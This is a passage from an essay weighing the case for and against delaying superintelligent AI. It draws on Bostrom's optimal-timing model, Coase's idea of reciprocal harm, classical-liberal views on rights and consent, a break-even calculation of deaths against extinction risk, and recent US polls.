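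"Murder" is the wrong word, because a legislator who votes for a pause is trying to save lives. If lawmakers are murderers because a delay will probably cause deaths, as Andreessen's principle implies, then so are developers whose dangerous releases will probably cause deaths. But the more modest claim that delay can cause deaths is hard to deny, as Broughel's example of golden rice suggests.

### Bostrom's patient

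Nick Bostrom, whose earlier paper on black-ball technologies Toner criticised, makes a detailed case against long delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He points out that 170,000 people die every day, so life without superintelligence isn't safe either. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who might die on the operating table but will soon die without the operation, and rejects the common comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette.

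His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person has 40 years left to live. With it, he assumes, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the assumption about medicine. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be about 33%.

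People could also wait while researchers make AI safer. Bostrom next supposes that the risk falls by a constant proportion each year, and he weighs the reduction against the deaths that occur in the meantime. The best time to wait is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p₀ is the risk of launching today, r is the continuous rate at which the risk falls, m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40) and m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400). If the answer is negative, it is best to launch at once. Suppose the risk today is 20%. If research halves it every year, the formula gives a wait of about two and a half years, by which time the risk is about 3%. If research reduces it by only 1% a year, the best choice is to launch immediately, because waiting achieves too little.

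The best wait in Bostrom's model usually gets somewhat longer if people care less about the distant future, or value an extra year less when they already expect a very long life. He finds that long delays are best only if the initial risk is very high and safety improves at a moderate pace. In a more elaborate version, researchers learn fastest once they have a finished system to study. He therefore favours reaching that point quickly and then being ready to pause, perhaps for months or a few years, before full deployment.

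Bostrom's position is far from Andreessen's, since Bostrom thinks a well-timed pause could save lives. But he warns that a badly run pause could push the work into military programmes or less cooperative countries, leave behind a powerful system of control, or become permanent. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and he considers only people already alive.

One of his assumptions overstates the harm of short delays. He uses a constant death rate of one in 40 a year, which would mean about 205 million deaths in the first year among the world's 8.2 billion people. The actual rate of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year. At that lower rate, the wait grows from two and a half years to more than four in the example where research halves the risk every year. The death rate would rise as today's population aged, but only gradually.

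A classical liberal will have more trouble with the comparison to surgery. A heart patient decides for herself whether to have the operation, but Bostrom's surgeon operates on everyone in the world at once, including people who have refused.

These patients also have conflicting interests. Bostrom acknowledges that people who are old, ill or poor generally have reason to want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. Suppose AI would give everyone 20 more years of life. A woman with five years left would gain on average at any risk below 80%, but a student with 60 years left would gain only at a risk below 25%. A launch at 50% risk would therefore improve the woman's prospects and worsen the student's. Nozick would say that her gain does not compensate for the student's loss, because they are separate people.

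### Harm in both directions

Before Ronald Coase, economists usually treated a polluting factory as the party that does harm and asked how the law should restrain it. In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), Coase objected that harm is reciprocal. Smoke harms the neighbours, but stopping it harms the factory's owner and the customers who lose its goods. The law has to choose which harm to allow. His advice, quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Resolving Disputes* (2023), is "to avoid the more serious harm".

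Coase uses an example about cattle to show that if bargaining cost nothing, the law would affect who pays for crop damage but not how many cattle graze. A rancher is thinking of keeping a third steer, which would destroy $3 of his neighbour's crops. If the law makes him pay for the damage, the steer costs him an extra $3. If it doesn't, the neighbour will offer him up to $3 not to keep the steer, so he gives up $3 by keeping it. Either way, he keeps the steer only if it is worth more than $3 to him after his other costs.

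Bargaining over AI would be even harder than bargaining over factory smoke. Patients who hope for a cure can't buy permission from eight billion people, and many future patients don't yet know they will be ill. The initial legal rule would therefore largely determine the outcome. Developers will probably go ahead if they may build whatever they like, but will have to stop if they need everyone's consent.

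Coase writes that when people cannot bargain, the choice of legal rule affects how much value an economy produces. He thinks direct regulation is most likely to help when a harm affects many people, as smoke does. But he also says that regulators are fallible and open to political pressure, that economists tend to overestimate the advantages of regulation, and that it is often best to do nothing. A follower of Coase would ask supporters of AI rules to count the cures that a delay might prevent, and their opponents to count the possible victims of an AI disaster.

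People who believe in rights can accept Coase's symmetry only up to a point. Stopping a burglar harms the burglar, but a judge does not weigh his loss against the householder's before deciding who should keep the property. Coase asked which arrangement produces the most value, while a rights theorist first asks what each person was entitled to. In the case of slowing AI, a rights theorist would ask whether the patient was entitled to the cure.

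### Withholding a benefit

Classical liberals usually answer that withholding a benefit is different from inflicting a harm. Millions of strangers could each save a man who is dying because he needs a kidney, but they don't need his consent to keep both of theirs, because the kidneys are their own. In the same way, people who refuse to let an AI company endanger their lives don't need permission from the patients whom AI might save. This weakens the complaint that the victims of a delay never agreed to it.

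Mill offers some support for this answer. He writes in *On Liberty* that a person pursuing a legitimate aim often "intercepts a good" that others "had a reasonable hope of obtaining", and that society gives those others no right to be spared the disappointment. But Mill is thinking of rivals for a job or a prize. His remark clearly covers a developer that chooses to slow down, even if patients were counting on its next model. It gives less support to a government that forces a developer to slow down, because Mill wanted a justification for every use of compulsion.

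Two people argued about this difference in an online discussion of Bostrom's paper. One said that someone who stops an operation by holding a gun to the surgeon's head harms the patient, and that a government does the same when it forces AI companies to hold back medical progress. He distinguished this from choosing not to work on medicine. The other replied that force was not what mattered, because a surgeon who walked out halfway through an operation would harm the patient without any force, and the patient could sue. If someone forced a scientist to retire early, the scientist would have a complaint, but the people he might have cured would not, because they had no right to his future work.

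The first writer thought lawsuits were irrelevant, since the deaths would be worth preventing whether or not anyone could sue. His opponent conceded that a person who dies has suffered a harm, but he blamed the disease, not the regulator, and preferred to call such deaths a "cost" of regulation. The choice of word matters because people usually demand a stronger reason for harming someone than for failing to help.

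The surgeon's patient has an agreement with a particular person for a treatment that already exists, while someone who might benefit from a future AI system has no such agreement and no existing treatment. A government that switched off a model a hospital was already using to find tumours would therefore resemble the gunman, but one that only forbade a company to train a larger model would be closer to someone who forced the scientist to retire. Patients have a stronger complaint against rules that take away tools they already rely on than against rules that delay new ones.

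### Willing buyers and sellers

Even so, a ban does more than withhold a benefit. Nobody has to give the dying man a kidney, but suppose a stranger offers to sell him one for $50,000 and the law forbids the sale. Many libertarians would say that the state shares responsibility for his death, because it forcibly stopped a deal between two willing adults that endangered nobody else. A ban on AI likewise stops companies from using it to develop new treatments and sell them to willing patients. If AI were no danger to outsiders, the state could not excuse such a ban by saying that it had merely withheld a benefit.

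If AI endangers outsiders, the buyer and the seller can't settle the matter between themselves. Suppose the surgeon's equipment might explode and destroy the block of flats next door. If the danger is serious, the residents may insist that he move the operation somewhere safer, even if the patient might die in the meantime. The patient's right to buy a kidney doesn't include a right to put the residents' lives at risk. But if the chance of an explosion is one in 10 billion, the residents have no good reason to interfere, and stopping the operation wrongs both the surgeon and the patient.

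Whether the state may slow AI therefore depends on whether the danger to outsiders is large enough to justify force, not on the distinction between harming people and failing to help them. If the danger is large enough, a patient who dies during the delay has suffered a misfortune, but the state has not violated his rights. His death still counts against the policy. Mill would weigh it against the harm prevented, and Hayek would count it among the rule's bad effects. Nozick's principle of compensation would not help the patient's family, because it covers people whom the state forbids to act, not people who would have benefited from the act.

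### A break-even sum

About 60 million people die each year out of a world population of about 8.2 billion. Suppose, purely for illustration, that AI would prevent every death from the day it arrived, and that a law delays it by a year. The delay would allow 60 million deaths, while extinction would kill 8.2 billion people. On average, the delay prevents more deaths than it allows if it reduces the chance of extinction by more than 60 million divided by 8.2 billion, or about 0.73 percentage points. If AI would have prevented only a tenth of the deaths, the threshold falls to 0.073 points, or about one chance in 1,400.

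The table gives the reduction in the chance of extinction, in percentage points, that would justify delays of different lengths.

| Length of delay | If AI would prevent every death | If AI would prevent a tenth of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.06 | 0.006 |
| One year | 0.73 | 0.073 |
| Ten years | 7.3 | 0.73 |

Someone who accepts the superforecasters' risk estimate of 0.38% could not justify delaying AI by a year if AI would prevent every death, even if the delay removed the whole risk. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the delay would have to remove about a fifth of the risk. Someone who puts the risk at 10% could justify the delay even if AI would prevent every death, as long as the delay removed about a fourteenth of the risk.

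Even a tenth may be too high for the first few years. Bostrom notes, in discussing systems just short of superintelligence, that many new treatments must go through long clinical trials and then take more time to spread worldwide. A pause on only the most powerful general models might also let much of medical AI continue.

The sum counts deaths rather than years of life. Most people who die in a given year are old. If the people AI saved lived another 10 years on average, while the average person had 40 left, the reduction needed to justify a year's delay would fall from 0.73 points to about 0.18. This adjustment would largely disappear if AI could make old people young again, as Bostrom assumes. The sum also leaves out everyone who would be born if humanity survived, and counting them could justify much longer delays.

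Other omissions make delay look better than it may be. If researchers learned nothing about safety during a year's delay, people would die for no gain, and a pause that moved the work to a more reckless developer could increase the danger. Advanced AI might also help prevent other catastrophes, such as an engineered pandemic. But the sum also gives equal weight to deaths AI causes and deaths it would have prevented. Anyone who thinks killing is worse than failing to save would accept a delay for a smaller reduction in risk.

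### Polls and consent

American polls suggest that most people don't want to take this gamble, although pollsters seldom describe it as one. In late September 2026, the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters about superintelligent AI, which it defined as AI that surpasses people at almost everything, from doing science to changing minds. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% believed that humans would keep little or no control over it. The definition mentions neither longer lives nor a chance of extinction, so the answers don't show how people would trade one against the other.

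Other polls differ on how much restraint people want. Americans in a September CBS News poll, *Will AI harm humans?*, wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Common Dreams reports that more than two-thirds of voters agreed with a proposal in Congress to pause AI development until guardrails are in place and to ban superintelligence completely. Because the proposal combines two measures, some voters may have agreed with it while supporting only one of them.

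Wording can change poll results greatly. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* asked 1,007 likely voters about a local data centre. 57% chose a ban when the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, but only 38% did when the alternative came with compulsory safeguards. People may also support policies that conflict. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which has campaigned for a pause, found that nearly three-quarters of American adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until someone proves it safe. At least a third must therefore have supported both.

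*The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a poll of 1,502 registered voters conducted for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a politician whom the AI industry had opposed. Democrats and Republicans agreed that the public, not billionaires in Silicon Valley, should decide the future of AI. The same voters ranked AI last among 13 issues they cared about.

A public decision can give a law democratic authority, but in a theory of rights it is not consent, because each person can consent only for herself. If 58% of the spectators at a boxing match vote that everyone must fight, the other 42% have not agreed to be hit. A majority in favour of superintelligence could not accept the risk for the people who voted against it, nor could an American majority accept it for the rest of the world. Mill lets any number of people settle by mutual agreement what concerns only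 themselves, but he notes that the law does not hold people to agreements that violate the rights of third parties.

Majority opposition to superintelligence does not settle the matter either. If the technology endangered nobody, the 58% would merely dislike what other people were doing, and Mill wrote *On Liberty* to protect individuals from such majorities. If it puts everyone in serious danger, one person's refusal is enough for the harm principle to apply, whatever the majority thinks. The polls cannot measure how serious the danger is, but they show that no developer could honestly claim to have everyone's consent.
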